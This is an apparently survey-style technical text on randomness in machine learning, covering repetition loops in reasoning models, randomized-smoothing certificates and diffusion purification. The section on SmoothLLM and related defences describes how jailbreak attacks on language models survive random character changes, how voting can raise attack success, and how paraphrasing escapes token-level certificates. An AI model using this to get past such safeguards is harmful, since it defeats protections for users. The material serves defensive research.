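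The chaotic runs separated at about the rate their Lyapunov exponents predicted. In the periodic loops, the feedback usually shrank the rounding error. This contrast depends on high precision. In the commonly used 16-bit BF16 format, nearly all the runs, including the periodic ones, separated within one or two steps.

### Different texts, often the same answer

A change in the text matters less if the answer stays the same. Jones gave Qwen2.5-7B 256 school mathematics word problems from GSM8K, in batches of 16 and again in batches of 8. With Soft Thinking, 21% of the answers changed between the two runs. When Jones fed both runs the same recorded averages, only 6% changed, so most of the difference came from feeding rounding errors back into the loop. With ordinary greedy decoding, 2.3% changed. Soft Thinking got at most 30% of the answers right in this test, compared with 89% for greedy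 decoding.

Jones then repeated the change of batch size with three reasoning models that answered 74% to 90% of the problems correctly. With ordinary sampling, 10% to 22% of the answers changed. The random draws depended only on the step number, so this was close to a shared-noise comparison. All 132 changed answers came from problems where at least one run reached its length limit, and none came from the 477 cases where both runs finished within the limits.

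These models can often reach the same answer despite a rounding error if the output limit lets them finish. But in the only model that Jones retested with a longer limit, 17% of the sampled answers to 128 problems still changed. The experiment changed only the rounding, and a wrong fact or a mistaken step could have a larger effect.

### Repetition loops

Returning to the same course after a perturbation, which has counted as a success so far, is a failure when a language model has settled into repeating the same passage. Greedy decoding may keep the model in this loop until the text reaches its length limit, and noise can help by pushing the model out.

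In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models loop on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They generated 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1. An answer counted as looping if the same string of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. The table gives the rates for greedy decoding.

| Model | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
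|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Every reasoning model looped less as temperature rose, and looping largely disappeared at the higher settings. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy answers to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. The two OpenThinker3 models were trained on answers written by QwQ-32B, yet looped far more than their teacher. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop only as often as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the loops to errors in learning.

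They describe two ways such errors lead to loops. The first begins with a step that is hard to learn. Suppose the teacher makes progress with probability 1 − p and goes back to the start with probability p. The way to make progress differs across n equally common situations, which the student cannot tell apart. The student therefore has to use the same probabilities in all of them, and the best fit to the training data matches the overall frequencies. With that fit, the student still goes back with probability p, but it takes each of the n ways forward with probability (1 − p)/n.

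With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher moves forward 70% of the time. The student gives each of the five ways forward a probability of 14%, and going back 30%. Greedy decoding therefore always goes back, although the student moves forward 70% of the time if it samples at temperature 1. On average, the student takes 409 visits to this decision to get past it at temperature 0.1, about 1.9 at temperature 0.5 and 1.4 at temperature 1. But the five ways forward are equally likely at every temperature, and only one of them is right.

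Pipis and colleagues tested this with a small transformer that had to reach a goal along one of five paths from a central point. With greedy decoding, the model often moved back and forth at the start and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. Higher temperatures made the loops much shorter but raised the success rate only to about chance.

Sampling helped more when the training examples also included wrong turns, which taught the model to go back and try another path. At temperature 1, the model then reached the goal in 72% of cases, taking an average of 67.4 steps. A perfect learner would almost always have reached it, in an average of 24.6 steps. The noise got the model out of the loop but did not enable it to identify the right path.

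In the second mechanism, the learning errors are small but persistent. The teacher chose among the five paths with equal probability, and the student learned probabilities close to 20% for each. However, its slight preference for one path tended to persist, and its first choice was the same on successive visits to the starting point about 80% of the time. Greedy decoding therefore kept repeating failed paths and reached the goal in 44% of cases. Sampling raised success to about 99%, with almost the same number of steps as the teacher. Raising the temperature is an adequate remedy for this kind of error, because the student needs only enough randomness to try another path.

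Real models show signs of the first problem too. Pipis and colleagues stopped OpenThinker3-1.5B just before it fell into a loop on one AIME problem, then sampled 50 continuations from that point from both it and its teacher, QwQ-32B. At temperature 0.7, only one of the student's continuations contained a key insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, 8 of the student's continuations and 32 of the teacher's did. This is one problem, and another language model judged the continuations, but the difference is large.

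Sampling can also offset some damage to the model itself. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models whose weights had been rounded to 2 bits each to save memory. In Qwen3-32B, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of looping answers from 28.8% to 18.0% and raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The same change did not help the smaller Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy stayed at about 16% to 17%, and almost every answer looped or reached the length limit at both temperatures.

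### How much noise it takes to leave a loop

The softmax also determines how hard a loop is to leave. Suppose that the next token in the loop leads its only competitor by a score gap Δ. The probability of leaving at that step is

1/(1 + e^(Δ/T)),

which is close to e^(−Δ/T) when the temperature is low. For a gap of 2, this gives 0.13% at temperature 0.3 and 3.4% at temperature 0.6. For a gap of 4, even temperature 0.6 gives only 0.13%. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that this has the same form as the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions, with the gap in place of the energy barrier. When there are many competitors, their contributions add up, and at low temperatures the smallest gap in the loop dominates.

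The barrier rises as the loop continues, because each repetition makes the next one more likely. Farid measured this in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which fell into a loop on 37 of 40 prompts under greedy decoding. The median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth.

In most of the measured loops, the gap levelled off, so sampling at any temperature above zero would eventually end the loop, though perhaps not before the text reached its length limit. If the gap had kept growing by a fixed amount with every repetition, the model would have had some chance of staying in the loop forever at any temperature. A typical GPT-2 loop had an even chance of surviving one repetition at a temperature of 0.67, and of surviving 1,024 repetitions at 0.40. Whether a loop traps the model therefore depends on how long the model keeps generating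 as well as on the temperature.

Larger models needed more noise to leave a repetition loop. In the Pythia family, the temperature that gave a 50% chance of leaving within 16 repetitions rose from 0.43 at 70 million parameters to 0.64 at one billion. This is compatible with the finding that larger reasoning models loop less often, because a model that rarely enters loops can still be unlikely to leave one.

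Raising the temperature too far makes the text incoherent rather than repetitive. Farid counted GPT-2's text as coherent if it was not much more repetitive than human writing and not much harder for a second language model to predict. The coherent share peaked at 82% at temperature 0.8, but was below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9. Pythia-160M also peaked at 0.8, with 71%. Larger models stayed coherent over a wider range of temperatures. These measures do not test whether the text makes sense.

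Farid found a similar pattern in a very small test of a reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, using 18 GSM8K problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model solved 28% of the problems at temperature 0.2, 61% at 0.6 and 22% at 1.0. At 0.2, it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it reached the token limit in 13 of the 18 cases. The model's developers recommend a temperature of 0.6, and DeepSeek-R1's developers recommend between 0.5 and 0.7.

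Adding noise only after a loop has started works less well. When Farid raised GPT-2's temperature on detecting a loop, the share of texts that ended in one fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still too repetitive. Going back to the first token of the loop and sampling again from there removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts remained repetitive. The text before the loop already made repetition likely, and resampling did not change that text.

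### Recovering from a wrong step

More often, a chain of reasoning contains an ordinary mistake that the model could correct later. Sampling might help the model find the correction, but it might also introduce new mistakes.

Suppose each step introduces an error with probability 1% if the reasoning is correct so far, and corrects an existing error with probability 5%. In the long run, the reasoning is wrong 17% of the time. If sampling doubles both probabilities, this share stays at 17%. If it doubles only the probability of a new error, the share rises to 29%. If greedy decoding never corrects an error, 63% of the chains are wrong after 100 steps. Whether sampling helps depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and final accuracy alone does not reveal them.

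*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a wrong first step can significantly reduce the accuracy of the final answer. It proposes randomly sampling several first steps and continuing only the good ones, before an error can spread. This reduced computation by up to 70%.

Models also treat their own errors differently from a user's. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model's answer to 1 + 1 begins with a planted error, "The answer is 3", and the model stops without correcting it. When the same error appears in the user's message, the model points it out, so a lack of knowledge evidently does not explain its failure to correct its own answer. Random token choices could in principle lead the model to begin a correction, but the example does not test this.

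The most direct test plants an error in a partly finished solution and lets the model continue. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) had another model alter the first 100 tokens of a solution, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. It then compared how often the original model reached the right answer with and without the alteration. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) applied several kinds of changes and sampled eight continuations after each one. Both papers used a temperature of 0.6, so they cannot separate the effect of sampling from the model's general ability to recover.

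Comparisons of overall accuracy give only indirect evidence, and most of the differences are small. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B solved 66.7% of a small set of math problems with greedy decoding and 60.0% at temperature 0.6, although its sampled reasoning was about 20% longer. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49 correct answers out of 156 at temperature 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1.0. The one-answer difference is too small to support the paper's suggestion that moderate randomness can help.

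At high temperatures the harm is clearer, and much of it comes from very unlikely tokens. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) hid 16 pieces of information in novels of up to a million tokens and asked models to retrieve them. At temperature 1.5 and the greatest length, models found 48% of them with unrestricted sampling and between 73% and 78% with each of three rules that strictly exclude unlikely tokens. The longer text made the model less certain of the answer's first token, which gave wrong tokens a larger share of the probability.

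The same applied to long mathematical reasoning. With one strict rule, average accuracy on recent contest problems was 39.6% at temperature 1 and 40.2% at temperature 1.3. With a looser rule, it fell to 27.4% at temperature 1.3. A system can therefore remove most of the wrong tokens that sampling would otherwise add and still choose randomly among plausible continuations, which is the part that could help it recover.

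The role of sampling is clearer when the system first removes the error. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) has a model identify the step where its reasoning went wrong, deletes everything from that step on and generates a new continuation. Greedy decoding would normally produce the same wrong step from the same text, so some randomness is needed to get a different one. The benefit depends on finding the error and on the model giving a better step enough probability.

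Language models can also be trained on deliberate errors, like the robots in the previous section. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) randomly corrupts parts of a model's internal state during training so that the model has to learn to detect and repair the errors. But *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that inserting artificial errors into written reasoning did not teach models to correct themselves on small multiplication and Sudoku problems. One difficulty it examines is that the inserted errors differ from the model's own. Laskey and colleagues dealt with the same problem in robots by matching the noise in the demonstrations to the learner's errors.

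## Randomized smoothing: a guarantee obtained by averaging over noise

In most of the systems described so far, the user gets the result of a single random run. Randomized smoothing instead takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. Tests against known attacks cannot establish this, because someone may find a stronger attack later.

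Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for this method, but both were looser than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius provable for Gaussian noise without more information about the classifier.

### The procedure and the theorem

Certifying one image takes two batches of noisy copies. The system makes each copy by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, where colour values range from 0 to 1. The classifier labels a first batch of 100 copies, and the most frequent label becomes the candidate. The classifier then labels a much larger second batch, 100,000 copies in the original experiments, and the system counts how often the candidate appears. The second batch has to be fresh because the candidate may have led the first batch by chance.

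A standard confidence bound turns this count into p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives the candidate label. The bound is too high with probability at most α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001. If p is above 1/2, the system returns the label together with a certified radius,

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Otherwise it abstains. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from the first section, so a standard Gaussian number falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p.

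According to the theorem, the candidate remains the most probable label for every image less than R away from the original. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8. The proof holds for any classifier, including a random one.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose an attacker shifts the image by δ. The noisy copies then come from the same bell-shaped cloud, centred a distance |δ| away. All that the system knows about the classifier is that the images it gives the candidate label make up at least a share p of the original cloud. Of all regions with that share, the one that loses most when the cloud moves is everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. This region leaves out exactly the points that gain the most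 probability from the move. The boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image, so the share after the shift is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ).

In the worst case, where the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation δ, the probability of the original class under noise stays above 1/2 as long as |δ| is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Some classifiers have such a boundary, so no proof that uses only p and σ can give a larger radius.

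Total variation alone gives a weaker guarantee because it allows a larger change in the probability of a 99% likely event than can actually occur. For p = 0.99, it certifies a radius of 1.32σ, while the theorem certifies 2.33σ.

The number of copies limits the radius even when the classifier never makes a mistake. If all n copies receive the same label, the best available lower bound is p = α^(1/n), which is always below 1. The table shows the result for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

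| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

A thousand times as many copies therefore increase the largest possible radius only about two and a half times.

### Why the guarantee covers only the vote

Suppose a single noisy pass gives the correct label with probability 0.99, and an attacker perturbs the image by σ. Under the formula, that probability can fall to Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 0.91, so a single pass can be wrong nine times in 100 instead of once. The majority answer stays the same because 0.91 is still well above 1/2. A system that adds the same noise but classifies only one noisy copy does not have this guarantee.

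Closer to the edge of the radius, the vote may fail to produce an answer. With a perturbation of 2σ, a single pass may be right only 63% of the time. If there are two labels, a vote over 100 copies will then rarely return the wrong one. But to keep the error probability below 0.001, the system needs at least 67 copies with the same label, so it will abstain about 78% of the time. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this to force abstentions. The certificate rules out a different answer (except with probability α), but it does not ensure that a vote over so few copies will produce any answer.

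As in the first section's linear example, the noise masks the perturbation without shrinking it. This masking limits how far the perturbation can shift the share of votes, and the vote then removes most of the run-to-run variation that the noise caused.

Smoothing adds no robustness to a classifier with a flat boundary between two labels, because the smoothed classifier is identical to the original, as Cohen and colleagues show. If the boundary lies at distance r, the candidate's probability is Φ(r/σ) and the certified radius is exactly r at any noise level σ. Smoothing can help when the boundary is irregular, with small pockets of wrong labels close to the image. A targeted attack can reach such a pocket, but random noise seldom lands in it, so the pocket changes few votes.

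This also explains how the noise can be much larger than the perturbations it protects against, in line with the results of Fawzi and colleagues. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has a total length of about 194, a hundred times the largest radius in the table.

The guarantee also requires counting the votes from every noisy copy. Some systems discard copies on which the classifier is unsure and count only the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that this can make the usual radius too large. In their one-dimensional example, the input is −0.1 and the noise has standard deviation 1. The classifier is confident only below −1, where it chooses the first label, and above 1, where it chooses the second. The first label gets 18.4% of all copies and the second 13.6%, so the first gets 57.6% of the votes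 that remain. Putting 57.6% into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the majority changes at 0, which is 0.1 from the input.

The mistake is ignoring that the proportion of discarded copies also changes when the input moves. Calculating each share out of all copies, including the discarded ones, corrects it. With two competing shares, the radius is half of σ·(Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)), which is exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the supposedly safe radius of a published confidence filter, so the problem also occurs outside constructed examples.

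### Accuracy, computation and dimension

The theorem applies to any classifier, but it certifies very little unless the classifier can recognize objects through heavy noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply when a network is trained only on clean images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius.

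The usual remedy is to train on noisy images, which can reduce accuracy on clean ones. Another is to have a diffusion model remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The guarantee still holds, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one classifier under the theorem.

More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% ordinary accuracy with σ = 0.25 and certified 49% of images at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, they certified 12% at radius 3, but ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

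Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds. Producing an answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and σ = 0.25, but the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, the abstention rate fell to 1%.

Some proposed shortcuts weaken the guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certification step with a single pass and a threshold calibrated on sample images. In one ImageNet test at radius 0.14, this method approved 56% of images, while smoothing with 2,000 passes certified 70%. The single-pass method ensures that the system will rarely approve an answer that an attacker has changed, but only on average over many inputs, not for any particular image or category.

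Lin and colleagues reduce the number of passes by estimating the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network around the image. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. But a linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, and the noise in smoothing is large. An error in the approximation could make the estimated probability too high, which would make the radius too large.

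The guarantee is also weak against attacks that change every pixel slightly. A change of up to 8 brightness levels in each of the 150,528 colour values has a length of up to about 12. Even with 100,000 unanimous copies, certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. A radius of 1 covers changing every value by the same amount only if that amount is less than one brightness level. This limit comes from the guarantee itself, because with Gaussian noise and no further knowledge of the classifier, the perturbations we can rule out form exactly a ball, which contains very few of the perturbations that change every value slightly.

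Higher resolution does not necessarily make this worse. Suppose an image is enlarged from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels. Averaging each block of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so the image can tolerate four times as much noise and the radius can be four times as large. But changing every pixel by a given amount also produces a perturbation four times as long, so the certified change per pixel stays the same.

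### Current results and deterministic certificates

Better denoisers and classifiers have raised certified accuracy considerably since 2019. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares smoothing at fixed noise levels with a system that selects a level for each image. All its fixed-noise results in the table below use a 552-million-parameter diffusion model as the denoiser and a 305-million-parameter classifier, without further training.

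If the noise level is chosen separately for each image, an attacker could try to change the choice. Sun and colleagues proved that the certificate remains valid if the noise level is the same everywhere within the certified radius. They therefore use a second smoothed network to choose the level and certify that choice, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii.

The main alternative to smoothing uses no noise. If a network's output can change by at most K times the change in its input, and its score lies s above the decision threshold, no perturbation shorter than s/K can change the answer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a network for which K is 1. Its matrices preserve lengths, and its other operations, such as shifting parts of the image sideways, never increase the distance between two inputs. Unlike smoothing, this method limits the gap between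 the original and perturbed outputs in every run. It needs only one pass through the network and has no failure probability, but it works only with specially designed networks.

| Method, ImageNet | No perturbation | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best noise level for each radius | 57–67% | 49% | 37% | – | 19% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
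| Smoothing with a denoiser, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Smoothing with noise chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% | – | – |

The zero in the second row is due to the number of copies. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is 1.6, however good the classifier is. Choosing the noise level separately for each image avoids this cutoff, but at each of these radii, one of the two fixed levels does better. The method is therefore useful mainly when a single system has to cover both small and large perturbations.

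At radius 1, smoothing certifies 30 percentage points more than LipNeXt, although the largest LipNeXt model has two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues note that most tests of smoothing cover at most 1,000 images because certification is so slow. The resulting uncertainty of a few points is far too small to explain the difference. The gap is smaller at radius 0.14, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2% and Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56.1% for smoothing with 2,000 passes and a more lenient failure probability of 0.05.

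On CIFAR-10's small images, the deterministic method now nearly matches smoothing. A LipNeXt model trained on additional generated images reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.42. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 reached 86.6% ordinary accuracy and 57.0% certified accuracy at the slightly larger radius of 0.5.

Hu and colleagues argue that even a failure probability of 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security requires absolute guarantees, and that reducing it takes many more copies. But with 100,000 unanimous copies and σ = 0.5, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million without adding copies reduces the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82, which weakens the second objection. The amount of computation is a stronger argument for the deterministic method, since a system that must certify every input in real time can seldom run thousands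 of passes for each one.

### Agents and attackers who react to the noise

An attacker has more options against an agent that acts in a loop, because it can watch how the agent responds to earlier noise and save its effort for moments when a perturbation would do the most damage. The noisy observations from the whole episode then no longer follow a shifted copy of the original Gaussian distribution, so the proof for images does not apply directly.

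*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) extended it to this case. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before passing it to the policy. The attacker can alter every observation, using everything that has happened so far except the current draw of noise. The squared lengths of all the perturbations in an episode can add up to at most B².

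Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. They then prove that, in the worst case, reacting to the noise does not help either. The worst possible damage is the same as that of an attacker who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. This brings back the formula for images. If the agent reaches a given total reward with probability p when nobody attacks it, it still does so under attack with probability at least

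Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 95% and B = σ, the guaranteed success rate is 74%. The agent runs through the episode only once, so it can't take a majority vote over many noisy runs. The guarantee therefore limits how far the agent's success rate can fall, whereas an image certificate ensures that the classifier's answer stays the same.

Earlier methods tried to certify each action separately, and a single uncertified action could make their guarantee for the whole episode useless. Kumar and colleagues allow individual actions to change. In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move matters much less when the ball is far from the paddle. In Pong and in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they could guarantee a higher reward against any attacker within the budget than undefended agents achieved under a practical attack.

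The bound holds even if the loop of agent and environment is chaotic, because the noise enters together with the perturbation and the loop amplifies both. But a chaotic agent may do badly with the noise alone, and its p would then be low even without an attack. If the attacker spreads the budget B over a long episode, the guarantee also covers only small perturbations at each step. With B = σ and 1,000 equally large perturbations, each can be at most about 0.03σ. The guarantee covers false observations but not a physical push or a change to the agent's hidden state.

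### Generated answers and random predictors

Randomized smoothing counts votes for each answer, but two texts from a language model rarely match word for word. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for models that answer questions about a picture. The method adds noise to the picture, leaves the question unchanged, and uses a second model to sort the answers into categories. The second model can label each answer as harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's possible commands, or group answers that have the same meaning. The votes are then counted by category. The theorem also covers random classifiers, so the model that answers the questions can sample its words at random.

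The judge can make mistakes. If it confuses two categories equally often in both directions, with probability e, and gives one of them a share q of the votes, the true share is

(q − e)/(1 − 2e).

For q = 90% and e = 5%, the corrected share is 94%. Such errors pull the measured share towards one half, so using it without correction gives a radius that is too small but safe. Seferis and colleagues conclude that one can use the measured share even without knowing e, as long as e is below one half.

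This depends on the errors being symmetric. Suppose the judge labels every harmless answer correctly but also labels 40% of the harmful ones harmless. If it labels 90% of all answers harmless, only about 83% are, and the radius computed from the 90% figure is too large. The certificate still holds for the judge's verdict, but not for whether the answers are harmless.

Seferis and colleagues also calculate that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual causes little loss, which matters when the model must generate a whole answer for each copy. The loss is greater for very large radii, as the table of unanimous votes shows. Their certificate covers only changes to the picture, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who rewrites the question.

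When the output is a number or a path instead of a category, smoothing usually takes an average. This can fail badly if the predictor is itself random and has several distinct outcomes. For example, a drone may have a clear path to the left or right of an obstacle, but the average of the two paths leads straight into it. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, therefore sort the noisy predictions into clusters, remove outliers and average only within each cluster. The system then picks a cluster at random, with probability proportional to its size.

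In a simulated drone task, this reduced collisions by 90% compared with the best previous smoothing method. For car movements, the predicted distribution was on average 27% closer to the real one. Unlike the guarantee for a classifier, this guarantee gives a minimum probability that the output falls within certain regions, one around each cluster, for all inputs within the radius. The system can still select different outcomes from run to run.

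### Text and SmoothLLM

Gaussian noise is poorly suited to raw text, because a letter or word cannot change by a small fraction. SmoothLLM, which defends language models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce something it was trained to refuse), makes random character changes instead. As *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes it, the system copies the prompt several times, alters each copy, generates a response to each and uses a classifier to check whether most of the responses are jailbroken.

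Unlike the image theorem, SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that changing k characters of the attacker's text is enough to make the attack fail. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, argue that this rarely holds in practice, since some attacks still succeed occasionally after such changes. Their version allows for a small remaining probability of success, which they estimate from data on real attacks. This is more realistic, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is for the attack in question, and a new attack may still succeed after changes that stopped the old ones.

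The assumption matters because a majority vote makes the more likely result even more likely. If an attack succeeds on each altered copy with probability 20%, it succeeds on a majority of five copies only 6% of the time. If that probability is 60%, it succeeds on a majority 68% of the time, so voting makes the attack more likely to succeed than using a single altered copy.

Tests on program code suggest that a few random changes are often too weak to stop attacks. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) adapted SmoothLLM to language models that look for security flaws. A vote over five altered copies reduced attack success by only 1.6 to 8.9 percentage points on three models. Stronger changes might disrupt more attacks, but they would make ordinary inputs harder to understand. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify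 Smoothing* (2026) proposes rectifying the disrupted prompts in a second step to better balance safety and usefulness.

A certificate for text can avoid assumptions about the attack by hiding most of the prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a system that keeps the structural parts of a prompt and a random selection of k of the N tokens that carry its meaning. If an attacker has replaced r of these tokens, the probability that a selection contains none of them is

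C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. A selection without any of the replaced tokens gives the same result as before the attack, so only the others can change their vote.

Suppose N is 100 and 99% of the selections lead to the correct verdict before the attack. The majority is then safe if more than 51% of the selections avoid the replaced tokens. This certifies the verdict against two replaced tokens with k = 20, and against twelve with k = 5. But a model given only five of 100 tokens will hardly ever be right on 99% of the selections, so the larger guarantee may be unattainable. If the model is given the whole prompt, every selection contains the attacker's changes and the method certifies nothing. An attacker who paraphrases the entire request replaces far more tokens than these certificates allow.

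## Diffusion purification: robustness that early tests overestimated

Voting over many noisy copies is slow, and some defences use a single noisy pass instead. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image that an attacker may have altered, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*.

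DiffPure first mixes the image x with Gaussian noise:

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise.

In the usual setting for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.90, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels out of 255, while most tests let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, usually adding a little fresh noise at each step.

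The noise is meant to submerge the perturbation, as described in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which proposed a similar defence called GDMP. Because the diffusion model learned only from clean images, it should turn the noisy picture into another clean one. The noise has to be strong enough to cover all of the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the content of the picture.

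Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, but the effect can be small. In one later experiment, the perturbations had an average length of 1.08, measured as in the previous section. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 on the same scale, so the noisy clean image and the noisy attacked image are about 6.3 standard deviations apart, and the total variation between them is 99.8%. A change of 8 levels is hard to see in a single noisy pixel, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and the small differences add up. The noise alone therefore hides very little of the perturbation, and most of the robustness has to come from the denoiser.

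A second theorem limits how far the purified image can be from the clean original. This limit is at least as large as the perturbation and grows with the amount of noise, so the theorem does not guarantee that purification brings an attacked image closer to the original.

### The results reported in 2022

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. With changes of up to 8 levels, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy, while the best comparable classifier trained on attacked images without extra data kept 65.2%. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, DiffPure kept 40.9% to 44.4% accuracy, depending on the classifier, and beat the earlier defences by 3 to 8 percentage points.

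DiffPure also did well against unfamiliar attacks. A classifier trained to withstand small changes in colour values kept 4.8% accuracy when the attacker slightly warped the image instead, while DiffPure kept 55.0%. It could also protect an existing classifier without retraining it.

When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the denoising steps, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, which they attributed to the loss of randomness. But the same drop would appear if the noise had only made the attack program fail, without protecting the classifier.

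### How noise misleads a test

Most strong attacks on image classifiers change the image in many small steps that follow the gradient. Fresh noise on every run makes that gradient random, as it does in the noisy networks described earlier.

Suppose that for one colour value, the average gradient is a tenth as large as its random variation. A single draw gives the right direction only 54% of the time. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 62%, and 100 draws to 84%. A test that uses one draw per step may therefore miss a damaging image and make the defence look stronger than it is.

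This had already happened with earlier defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on making their gradients useless to an attacker, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

Several of the broken defences were random. One switched off randomly chosen network units, and its designers had tested it with a one-step attack that used the gradient from a single random draw. An attack that took many steps and averaged the gradient over 10 draws at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another defence randomly resized each picture and added a border of random width. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered an attack on many more random patterns computationally impossible.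 Averaging over the patterns reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten passes.

Long chains of calculations, like noise, can make gradients useless. PixelDefend, an early purifier, had such a long chain that its designers thought nobody could follow gradients through it. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradients and reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%. Diffusion purifiers present both difficulties because they are random and run the same large network dozens of times.

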